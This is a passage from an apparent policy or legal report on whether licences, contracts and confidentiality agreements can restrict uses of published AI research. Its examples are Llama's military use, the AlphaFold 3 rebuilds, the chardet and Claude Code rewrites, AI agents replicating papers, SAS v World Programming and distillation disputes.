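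A developer can suspend a user's account without going to court, but this works only when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can see what users are doing. It does not stop someone who has already downloaded the weights, because they can run the model without an account. Enforcement is patchy even when the developer hosts the model. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, financial and legal advice although their developers' terms prohibited using them for professional advice.

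California has made enforcement compulsory for a single licence term. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI systems to include a term in their licences that keeps hidden labels on AI-generated content. A provider who learns that a licensee has disabled the labelling must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

Websites that host models can also enforce licences without a court. Hugging Face's content policy restricts uploads that violate an applicable licence, and in 2023 the company used a licence term to remove a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that the model's creator had built it on a voice-conversion project whose licence prohibited "religious and political activities", and that Hugging Face staff judged the model political. The company later said the removal request came from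 the rightsholder, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure.

The case shows that a use restriction on one component can have consequences for a product built on it, although removing the page did not delete copies that people had already downloaded. The example is not encouraging for people who want licences to prevent harm, because in many countries a singing Xi Jinping would be legitimate satire. Gorwa and Veale also point out that Hugging Face lets uploaders write any licence they like, so its staff may have to interpret vague terms that no court has considered.

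### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known apparent breach of an AI use restriction involved Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had adapted a Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned the model for military conversations, to help gather intelligence and inform operational decisions. They wrote that ChatBIT might later support strategic planning and command decisions.

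Meta's policy banned military uses, so this was a much clearer violation than most of those in the audits. Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the Chinese military "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But the company had already published the weights and could not take them back. Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms. They also found other papers that described using Llama for electronic warfare and policing in China.

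Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Meta's Joelle Pineau doubted that it was significant, because the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records. The case therefore leaves open whether Llama gave China a military advantage, but it shows that a ban from one of the world's richest companies failed to deter researchers who were willing to publish their work.

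Meta changed its policy the same month, November 2024, to allow use by US government agencies, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2025). RSIS mentions this while discussing cases where companies appear to have ignored their ethical principles. It can also be seen as an ordinary feature of private licensing, since whoever grants a licence can make exceptions to it. A researcher who contributes to a restricted release should therefore find out who will hold the rights, because an employer that holds them may later permit the use the researcher wanted to prevent.

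### Developers who dropped the restrictions

Some developers have given up use restrictions voluntarily. The Chinese company DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released R1, a later model, under the MIT licence. AI2 first released Dolma, a large collection of training text, under its own licence with use restrictions and then moved it to a permissive data licence. Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an open-source licence and then back to a RAIL.

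AI2's reason for changing Dolma's licence is the easiest to trace. The original licence defined derivatives broadly, which made it look strong on paper but meant that Dolma's restrictions would also have applied to AI2's own OLMo language models. According to McDuff and colleagues, changing the licence enabled AI2 to release OLMo under Apache 2.0.

McDuff and colleagues suggest that the other developers were motivated by uncertainty about terms that courts have not tested and that differ between licences. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it is plausible because a company choosing between two similar models has an obvious reason to prefer the one whose licence its lawyers already know.

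In January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that Google's Gemma still had a separate policy on prohibited uses. But Laufer and colleagues' family trees show that many people who modified Gemma had already relabelled their versions with permissive licences.

### Company lawyers and professional norms

Defenders of use-restricted licences can reply that lawsuits and GitHub audits miss compliance inside companies. If a company's lawyer reads the terms and tells the engineers to choose another model, the decision leaves no public record. Jewitt and colleagues studied public repositories, many of whose authors presumably have no legal department, and they leave closed-source software to future research.

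There is little direct evidence for this reply, but developers' moves to permissive licences fit it. Developers would gain little by removing use restrictions if nobody paid attention to them, so the moves suggest that at least some users read the terms. This is also a problem for the licences' defenders, because it would mean that the terms put off cautious users, including some with no harmful purpose.

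AI developers also seem to share a norm about what licences should forbid. McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences in 2024 and found that almost all prohibited discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, says it prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical uses. If public bodies chose models on that basis, developers would have a reason to keep the restrictions whether or not courts enforced them. But agreement among licence writers is not evidence that the licences change how users behave.

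A developer can at least make sure users see the terms. Hugging Face lets developers require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model, as BigCode did with its StarCoder model. Gorwa and Veale note that this makes the contract stronger. It also gives the developer a list of people to contact if something goes wrong.

Finding out what people do with the model afterwards is much harder. Existing software can scan public code for a restricted model, but McDuff and colleagues say it is less able to detect what the model is being used for. They suggest public channels for reporting violations, and hidden marks that would identify a model or its outputs. These measures might help catch someone who uses an image generator for harassment, because the images circulate. They would be much less useful to a group that forbids using its safety code to build more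 capable models, since a company could do that on its own computers and never publish the result.

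## Rebuilding a published method without the licensed code or weights

A licence on code or weights does not cover a version rebuilt from the paper, so it delays a company that dislikes its terms only until the company has rebuilt the method. AI coding tools are making rebuilding faster.

### From a paper to a working copy

The rebuilder uses the paper and its supplements to write a specification, which lists the inputs and outputs, the equations, the order of the steps and the settings. They then write new code that meets the specification. In machine learning, they also train a new model with that code and compare its results with the published ones. If the results differ, they look for a detail that they misread or that the paper left out, and try again.

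Copyright matters mostly at the coding step. It protects expression, not ideas, so the specification can include every equation and setting in the paper, in the rebuilder's own words. But code that copies or closely adapts lines of the original may infringe. Copying somebody else's dataset for training can raise a separate copyright question. The results reported in the paper are often enough to compare the new model with the original. Running the original model as well usually requires accepting its licence. Training the new model on the original's outputs would be distillation, which some licences restrict.

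A programmer who has read the original code may reproduce parts of it without noticing, and one who hasn't copied anything would struggle to prove it. Clean-room reimplementation is meant to supply that proof. Usually one team writes the specification and another, with no access to the original source, writes the code (Meeker, *The Chardet Controversy*). In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, Willison (2026) recounts the best-known example, Compaq's 1982 clone of the BIOS, the start-up software in IBM's personal computers.

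If the programmers never saw the original, any similarity between the two programs should come from the specification or from the job both programs do. The company still needs records of who saw what, and must make sure no original code slipped into the specification. A clean room is only a way to produce evidence of independent work, and copyright law does not require one. People who work from a paper with no released code have much the same evidence without special effort.

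### AlphaFold 3 and its rebuilders

AlphaFold 3 is an AI model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues described it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (*Nature*, 8 May 2024). Most of them worked at Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses the model to develop drugs.

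DeepMind published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code or weights and let scientists use the model only through a web server. Scientists complained that this made the work hard to reproduce, and DeepMind promised a release within half a year, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced on 11 November that the code and weights were being released for academic use. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to request the weights. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that the terms limit the weights and the model's output to non-commercial use by or for non-commercial organisations. A drug company therefore could not use them for its own research.

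By then other groups were rebuilding the model from the paper. Chai-1, from the company Chai Discovery, and Boltz-1 appeared as preprints in 2024, within eight months of the *Nature* paper. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* notes that Boltz-1's code and weights have the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Chai-1 also has a permissive licence. The Chinese company ByteDance released Protenix in January 2025 and an improved version, Protenix-v1, under Apache 2.0 in February 2026. Buntz (2025) reported in *OpenFold3 debuts as Apache-licensed protein co-folding model* that the OpenFold Consortium, which develops open AI tools for biology, released a preview of OpenFold3 under Apache 2.0 in October 2025. A second preview followed on 13 March 2026.

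The early rebuilt versions came close to AlphaFold 3 on most tasks. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* compares Boltz-1, Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 on two sets of structures. AlphaFold 3 scored slightly higher on a general measure of accuracy, probably because DeepMind had trained it on extra data for RNA and DNA. For proteins binding to each other or to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error. About 58% of AlphaFold 3's top predictions passed checks for physical plausibility, compared with 43% of Boltz-1's. A modified version, Boltz-1x, reached 97%.

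AlphaFold 3 kept a clearer lead on antibodies, which are very important to drug companies. On the FoldBench benchmark, it correctly predicted how an antibody binds to its target in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the other models. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* also found it generally better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and on T-cell receptors, another part of the immune system.

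It is less clear whether newer versions have caught up. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a review, reports that Boltz-2 beats AlphaFold 3, particularly on antibodies, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places it slightly below AlphaFold 3. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance reported that Protenix-v1 outperformed AlphaFold 3 on a range of benchmarks. Protenix-v1 had the same training data cutoff, model size and computing budget for predictions as AlphaFold 3, so newer data or a bigger model cannot explain the gain. In 2026, however, the OpenFold Consortium still listed antibodies as a major priority for improvement.

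### Chardet, rewritten in five days

Rebuilding software can be much quicker when there is no large model to train. Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same licence. The LGPL does not restrict use, but a RAIL on source code would raise much the same question about whether the licence's copyright terms still apply to a rewrite.

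Dan Blanchard, who has maintained the chardet library since 2012, wanted it to become part of Python's standard library, but its LGPL licence was an obstacle. Willison found a rewrite plan dated 25 February 2026, and Meeker dates the finished version, 7.0.0, to 2 March. Blanchard had Anthropic's model Claude write the new code, then reviewed and tested it. He kept the library's name and programming interface but switched to the MIT licence.

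Pilgrim objected two days later, arguing that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He said that their version was not a clean-room implementation, because they had had "ample exposure" to the old code, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

Blanchard admitted that he had not kept the separation a clean room requires, but called that separation "a means to an end, not the end itself". Its purpose was to produce independent code, and he thought he could show by measurement that his code was independent. A plagiarism detector found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous release, whereas earlier releases had typically scored 80% to 93%. He had also started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code.

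A low similarity score does not settle whether new code is derived from old code. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, yet most people would consider it derived from the original. Claude had also looked at one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties, and Willison thinks it very likely that Anthropic had trained Claude on chardet's code.

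Richard Fontana helped write version 3 of the LGPL, but he saw no basis for requiring the new code to use that licence, because nobody had identified protected expression from the old code in it. Meeker thinks this is probably the right copyright analysis. It seems stronger than Pilgrim's argument, since exposure to the old code makes copying more likely but does not prove it. A court could still weigh the old file or the training data differently, and Corbet expected a lawsuit to be expensive and uncertain.

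### The Claude Code leak

Around the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent. The leak exposed the software around the model, which assembles the model's instructions and turns a user's request into a series of actions. It did not include model weights. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the aftermath.

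People quickly copied the files to GitHub. Anthropic sent GitHub takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that strongly encourages websites to remove material when a copyright owner complains, without waiting for a court. GitHub temporarily disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate copies of Anthropic's public repository. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it.

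A developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite the core of Claude Code overnight in a different programming language. Claw-Code, as the rewrite was named, collected 100,000 bookmarks and became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. It was still online a month later. Takedown notices work well against identical copies, but a website is badly placed to decide whether a rewrite is legally a copy.

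The project's defenders cite audits that found no Anthropic source code in it. Jenkins still thinks it may count as a derivative work, but says no court has tested the question. Jin was responding to a leak rather than a published description, and the project was not a traditional clean room. But Anthropic would have difficulty claiming copyright, because Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own source code and US copyright requires a human author. As AI writes more research code, doubts about authorship may therefore weaken licences for that code, as they do for model weights.

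### How well AI agents replicate papers

Both of those rewrites began with working software. Rebuilding a method from a paper alone is harder, and current AI agents fail at it more often than they succeed.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) sorted 100 machine-learning papers by what was released with them, then had four AI agents try to reproduce one main result from each. The best success rate was 41% for papers with code, data and weights, 27% for papers without weights, where the agent had to train the model, and 15% for papers without code. This suggests that being unable to use the original code is a real obstacle, though each group contained different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole gap. An attempt cost about $12 on average. To save money, Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so stronger agents would probably do better.

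*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest models on 93 papers from fields including chemistry, biology and photonics. Agents had to rebuild a key experiment from each paper in the field's specialist software. GPT-6 Astra came first with an average score of 59%, but it fully reproduced only 13 papers, and there were 71 that no agent fully reproduced. Agents were better at setting up and running an experiment than at producing evidence that supported the paper's claim. Average scores varied by field, from 84% in computational materials science to 34% for radio-frequency filters.

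AI agents are now very good at the coding step. When *PaperBench*, a test of replicating machine-learning papers, came out in April 2025, the best agent scored 21%. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93% for its model Qwen3.8-Max and 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, using a version of the test that grades the code without checking whether it reproduces the results. These scores aren't comparable with the 2025 score, but they suggest that writing plausible code from a paper is no longer the main difficulty in rebuilding a machine-learning method.

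An AI agent can sometimes rebuild a method without the original code. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) describes a run in which the model received a paper on choosing training data for reasoning models, with no starter code. In about five days it wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results, then improved on the paper's method. This is a single success that Alibaba chose to publicise, but the task is very similar to what a company would do to rebuild the safety group's training method.

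People using agents have also tried replication on a large scale. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event where 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers from a major machine-learning conference. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* reports a higher success rate for one human researcher, who tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162.

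These figures probably understate what a determined company could do. In most of the benchmarks, agents worked alone and had one attempt at each paper, while a company could have engineers check the work and run it again. Developers can also train models specifically for replication. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to direct GPT-5.5, and the pair scored 8% higher than GPT-5.5 alone on papers from fields outside the smaller model's training.

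### What still slows a rebuilder

Papers leave out some of the know-how needed to rebuild a method, and *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) classifies it by where a rebuilder can find it. Some is in the code of earlier papers that the method builds on, and some is common practice in a field, such as standard ways of preparing data. The rest emerges only from running the code, for example when an experienced researcher sees from a training log that something is wrong. Agents are weak at this kind of checking. In 63 of the 400 runs that Salunkhe and colleagues studied, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

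Released code can supply many of the details that a paper omits, such as settings, even when its licence is restrictive. Reading the code makes it harder to prove that the rebuilt version is independent, and may mean accepting the licence. Still, publishing code with use restrictions may make a method easier to rebuild than publishing no code.

Private data can be a bigger obstacle. The teams rebuilding AlphaFold 3 were fortunate that biologists had been depositing experimental protein structures in public databases for decades. Drug Discovery Online (2025) reports that the OpenFold Consortium trained its model on more than 300,000 of these structures and also had to assemble a database of synthetic ones. A method that depends on hospital records or a company's user logs would be much harder to rebuild, even if the paper explained it clearly.

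Computing power matters too, but mostly for matching the original's full performance. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes an earlier effort to replicate AlphaFold 2 on 44 high-end processors. Training everything from scratch was too expensive, so the team used DeepMind's original weights to generate some of the training data. A company could not do the same with AlphaFold 3, because its terms restrict commercial use of the model's output as well as its weights. However, the AlphaFold 2 replica reached up to 90% of its final accuracy in under 3% of the training time. A rebuilder with a small budget may therefore get most of the capability, which could be enough for someone planning to misuse it.

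### How much time a licence buys

AlphaFold 3's licence kept companies from using its weights, but by the end of 2024 they could use a similar model, Boltz-1, commercially. That was less than two months after DeepMind issued the licence and less than eight months after the paper appeared. AlphaFold 3 kept its advantage on antibodies considerably longer, probably more because DeepMind did not release things such as its training code than because of the licence terms.

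Rebuilding ordinary software can take a few days, as with chardet, or a single night, as with Claw-Code. Those cases are a poor guide to how long it takes to rebuild a method that requires training a large model, and both rewriters could see or consult the original code. But the safety group's method would be fairly easy to rebuild if it worked with public data and an affordable amount of computing. A capable AI company might need between a week and several months.

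The delay would be longer for people who lack the skill or money to train a model and depend on downloading the group's weights. The licence still restricts these people to the extent that they obey it. A company that wants to use the method to build more capable models probably has both the skill and the money.

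## Contracts that limit what users do with what they learn

Copyright leaves everyone free to use an idea, but people can give up that freedom by contract. A company can rebuild a method from a paper without breaking any promise to the authors, unless it first agreed to terms that forbid doing so. A contract can therefore restrict use of the method itself, which a copyright licence on code or weights cannot do.

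For example, the safety group might require users to promise, before they can access its code, not to use anything they learn from it to build more capable models. A user who read the code and then wrote a different program to do the same thing would not infringe copyright but would still break the promise.

Researchers already work under terms like these. *Contractual Override*, by Hansen, Xu and Samberg, describes the licences that university libraries sign for journals and databases. Many forbid computer analysis of the texts, even where US fair use would allow the copying involved, and some restrict the use of plain facts. Publishers control access, so they can enforce these terms without going to court. They have cut off a whole campus over one user's alleged misuse, and some have demanded the retraction of papers whose authors allegedly broke a licence.

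AI companies use contracts just as widely. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) surveyed 86 AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. American courts generally treat such terms as contracts, even though few users read them.

These contracts have two main limits. They bind only the people who agreed to them, and other laws may override them.

### People who never agreed

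Privity matters more for information than for most goods because information is easier to pass on. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta sued Bright Data for collecting public posts from Facebook and Instagram, which Meta's terms forbade. Henderson and Lemley recount that the court rejected the claim because Bright Data could see the posts without logging in, and so without using an account subject to the terms.

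Someone who agreed to a contract may also pass the information to someone who didn't. Henderson and Lemley note that people hired to label data have quietly uploaded AI outputs to public datasets, where other developers find them. The AI company might have a claim against the user if the terms forbade sharing, or if the user was helping the other developer evade them. But the user may be an individual with little money, and the company usually can't enforce the terms against the developer who benefits.

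Courts have occasionally let restrictions on a particular object or piece of software bind its next owner. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for AI outputs, because AI companies usually claim no ownership of them and attach no contract to the text.

### SAS Institute v. World Programming

Courts can treat the same promise very differently, as a long dispute between two software companies shows. SAS Institute, an American company, sells software for statistical analysis. Its customers write their own programs in the SAS language, and for years they needed SAS's software to run them. World Programming Limited (WPL), a British company, set out to sell a cheaper product that could run the same programs.

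Between 2003 and 2009, WPL bought twelve copies of the SAS Learning Edition, a low-cost version for students. Anyone installing it had to click "Yes" to a licence that banned reverse engineering and limited use to "non-production purposes". WPL's developers ran the same programs through the Learning Edition and their own software, then adjusted their code until the results matched more closely. They never saw SAS's source code. Several SAS customers later switched to WPL.

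SAS sued in England in September 2009 and in North Carolina in January 2010. The English court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, to interpret the EU's 1991 directive on software copyright. On 2 May 2012, the EU court ruled in *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* that copyright in a program does not cover its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. It reasoned that protecting functionality would let companies "monopolise ideas".

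Under the directive, anyone with a right to use a program may observe, study and test it to work out the ideas behind it, and contract terms to the contrary are "null and void". The court held that WPL had this right even though its purpose went beyond what the licence allowed, because WPL had only loaded and run the software as a licensee may. The result might have been different if WPL had copied SAS's code. The court left open whether WPL had infringed the copyright in SAS's manuals.

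The English High Court then ruled for WPL on everything except the manuals. The Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* (2013), and in July 2014 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

SAS did much better in America, where the courts applied North Carolina law, as the licence provided. The trial judge found that WPL had broken the licence, and the Fourth Circuit's *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2017) upheld that finding. WPL argued that "reverse engineering" meant recovering the source code, and that "production" meant running software in a live business, as programmers use the word. The appeals court instead relied on dictionary definitions, under which reverse engineering included studying a product to learn how to make a similar one, and production included making a commercial rival. Either breach was enough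 to make WPL liable, without SAS having to prove copyright infringement.

In October 2015 a jury put SAS's loss at $26,376,635. It also found that WPL had obtained the licence by fraud and broken North Carolina's law against unfair trade practices. That law tripled the award to $79,129,905. But the Fourth Circuit refused SAS an injunction, partly because the jury's figure already included more than $12 million for losses after the trial.

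SAS had trouble collecting the money. It had recovered about $4.3 million from security that WPL had posted, according to Casemine, a legal database, when it asked the English courts to enforce the rest. In *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* (2018), the High Court refused. It held that SAS should have brought all its claims in the first English case, and that enforcement would conflict with the public policy against monopolising ideas. A 1980 statute on foreign judgments separately barred the tripled part of the award. Twenty Essex, a set of barristers' chambers, reports that WPL also won a counterclaim under that statute to recover multiple damages, the first known judgment of its kind in England. In March 2020, the American appeals court upheld two injunctions protecting SAS's award from attack in the English courts, according to AIPLA's *SAS $79 Million Win Shielded From UK Ruling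 by Fourth Circuit* (2020).

The American result is encouraging for the safety group in one respect, because a court enforced a click-through promise about what a user could do with what they learned, even though the user had copied no code. But SAS could show lost sales, unlike a group that gives its code away.

In the EU, a ban on learning from the group's code would probably be void. But the directive does not override every restriction on use, and it otherwise leaves contract law unchanged. For example, a promise not to run the code for surveillance does not stop anyone from studying how it works. The directive's right to study a program may not apply to model weights, because they may not count as a program.

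### When copyright law displaces a contract

The United States has no statute as clear as the EU directive. American defendants instead rely on preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and section 301(a) of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to the exclusive rights of a copyright owner. Most courts ask whether the state claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as such an element.

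In *ProCD*, a 1996 case about telephone listings, the Seventh Circuit decided that copyright law did not displace a contract limiting how buyers could use the listings. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that contract and copyright are not equivalent, because a contract affects only its parties while copyright restricts everyone. On this reasoning, copyright law would almost never displace a contract. Many courts have followed *ProCD*, but Henderson and Lemley list the Second, Sixth and perhaps Ninth Circuits as exceptions.

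The Second Circuit's decision in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) shows the other approach. Genius ran a website where music fans transcribed song lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions through another company and displaying them in search results. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued Google for breaking the website's terms of use. The court held that the Copyright Act displaced the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, even though it held no copyright. Courts often hold that the Act displaces such claims over uncopyrightable material too, since otherwise a company could use a contract to create a right that Congress had withheld.

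*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) added a second argument. X, formerly Twitter, sued the same data company that Meta had sued, this time for collecting and selling public posts. Judge Alsup, in a federal trial court in California, applied a test called conflict preemption and found that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so it had no right to exclude others from them. Its terms would also have prevented people from relying on fair use, and restricted the use of facts, such as user names, that Congress left free.

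Alsup was particularly concerned that X imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people. He distinguished this from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A signed agreement between the safety group and one company should therefore be safer than a notice that every visitor clicks through. The decision does not bind other courts, but it may persuade even some that follow *ProCD*, because Easterbrook did not address conflict preemption in that case.

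None of these three cases involved a research method. Carrying out a training method differs from copying or displaying a text, so a claim that someone broke a promise not to carry one out looks less like a copyright claim than Genius's did. Two appeals court decisions give this view some support. In *Montz v. Pilgrim Films* (2011), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim for payment for the use of a submitted idea. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that ideas fall outside the subject matter of copyright, so the Copyright Act does not displace a claim that someone took them. Henderson and Lemley consider *Dunlap* wrong and hope that other courts will ignore it.

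In an older case, *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit held that federal law overrode a state law enforcing contractual bans on decompiling, which means turning a finished program back into readable code. Courts in different parts of the United States could therefore treat a licence like SAS's differently.

### Bans on competing and bans on harmful use

AI companies' terms usually forbid harmful uses, such as fraud or disinformation, and also forbid using a model's output to develop a competing model. Henderson and Lemley argue that courts are much less likely to uphold the bans on competing than the bans on harmful uses.

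Their first reason is preemption. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers copies those answers and makes something new from them, and copyright gives its owners control over copying and adaptation. The AI company probably has no copyright in the answers, so it resembles Genius, which tried to control lyrics it did not own. A ban on impersonating people, by contrast, protects their privacy and reputation, and a court could treat the impersonator's harmful purpose as the extra element that separates the claim from copyright.

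The second reason is competition policy. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it requires customers not to compete as a condition of dealing with them. If the company sued for copyright infringement instead, the doctrine of copyright misuse could block the claim. In the leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software licence had barred customers from developing rival software for 99 years, and the court refused to enforce the copyright.

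Henderson and Lemley also see a double standard when AI companies defend training on other people's writing as fair use but prohibit others from training on their models' output. A judge might have little sympathy for a company that does both.

The best reply to this argument is *SAS*, in which SAS used its licence terms against a competitor and won $79 million, although most of that was awarded under the unfair-trade law. A jury can also calculate the losses a competitor causes. A ban on disinformation may be easier to defend in principle, but the AI company would struggle to show what a breach had cost it.

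The preemption argument is even weaker when customers pay for access, because courts are less inclined to displace a contract that includes a promise to pay. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) agrees that AI companies use contracts to control what copyright deliberately leaves unowned, but he wants courts to examine such terms closely rather than strike them all down. He also notes that courts have yet to examine many of these provisions, so Henderson and Lemley's ranking remains a prediction.

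The safety group's restriction does not fit neatly into either category. Its purpose is to prevent harm, but a ban on building more capable models would look to a judge much like a ban on competing. Henderson and Lemley would protect responsible-use terms unless they are a cover for commercial restrictions. A university group that sells nothing could more easily show that its terms are not a cover than an AI company could. Naming specific dangerous uses would help, but it would leave general capability work unrestricted.

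### Terms against distillation

Distillation has become the main practical test of bans on competing. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models over 16 million prompts. Chen and Zhang (2026) describe these accusations in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, written for the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* that Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, involving 28 million Claude responses, against operators linked to Alibaba. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot in September of wide-scale distillation.

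These are the American companies' allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is an industry-standard way to compress models and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Even if he is right on both points, that doesn't settle whether anyone broke a contract. A developer is free to distil its own model, but distilling another company's model may breach that company's terms.

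If the allegations are accurate, whoever opened the fraudulent accounts presumably accepted the terms, so privity is a smaller obstacle than proving their identity and collecting damages from a company in China. The accounts averaged only about 670 prompts each, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

Privity becomes an obstacle when a developer buys other people's conversations with a model, because the buyer need never open an account and so need never agree to the provider's terms. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct extraction may be fairly simple to stop, but that the trade in conversations is much harder to prevent. American anti-hacking law is unlikely to help, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break it merely by misusing a system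 they may lawfully access.

The companies have therefore looked to governments for help, and US officials have threatened sanctions. In July 2026 Beijing in turn accused American firms of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, criticises Washington for calling training on the world's writing fair use but training on American models' outputs an attack, the same double standard that Henderson and Lemley saw in the companies.

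One Chinese company seems to have avoided distillation by choice. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic did not include ByteDance in its accusations. The case shows that a large company can forgo a useful technique years before anyone threatens it with sanctions, though it does not prove that contract terms caused the decision.

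### Celera's contracts and the human genome

The best evidence of how contracts affect later research comes from genetics. Around 2000, the private company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. The public project released its sequences for anyone to use. Celera published its draft in 2001 but controlled use of the data through contracts. Academics could use the data free of charge for non-commercial research if they agreed not to redistribute it, while companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use.

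The economist Heidi Williams studied the effects in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). For a time, some genes were available only from Celera, while others were already public. Williams compared the two groups by counting later scientific publications about each gene and checking whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. She also followed individual genes to see whether research on them changed when Celera lost control of them.

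Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20–30%. The comparison was not randomised, and the public project may have left less interesting genes until last. Comparisons of genes sequenced at about the same time, and of the same gene before and after its release, make it less likely that this explains the whole difference.

Celera's contracts covered only its own data, so researchers could avoid the restrictions once the public project had sequenced the same genes and made them available without restriction, which it finished doing by 2003. Williams found that research on the genes Celera had held continued to lag, even though the restrictions had lasted two years at most.

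Celera's contracts had a measurable effect partly because a gene sequence was expensive to reproduce and the company controlled the only copy. They also discouraged useful work, because they distinguished between commercial and non-commercial users rather than between harmful and beneficial ones. A contract covering the safety group's method could target misuse more precisely, but it would probably stop being effective sooner. A competitor with the published paper could rebuild the method for far less than it cost the public project to sequence a genome.

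## Confidentiality agreements and embargoes before publication

Before publishing a method, a research group can ask each person it tells to sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The signer promises to keep the method secret and use it only for an agreed purpose. People who already know about a finding can also agree on an embargo, a delay before any of them publishes. Both measures lose most of their effect once the paper is published.

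### What the recipient promises

Suppose the safety group wants a colleague at another university to test its training method before the paper comes out. Their agreement would start by defining the confidential information. Some agreements cover only documents marked "confidential", and others cover anything a reasonable person would expect to be secret. Many protect spoken information only if the speaker calls it confidential at the time and confirms this in writing within a few weeks. A researcher who explains an idea at a whiteboard and forgets the follow-up email may lose protection for it.

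The agreement would also state a permitted purpose, such as evaluating whether the method helps models resist attacks. This clause is stricter than any use restriction in a RAIL because it forbids every other use. If the colleague used the method to build a more capable model, they would break the agreement even if they told nobody.

The duty of confidentiality often lasts two to five years, although some agreements protect trade secrets for as long as they stay secret. The duty normally doesn't cover information that is public through no fault of the recipient, or that the recipient already knew, developed independently, or received from someone free to share it. The recipient usually has to prove that an exception applies, so it helps to keep dated notes.
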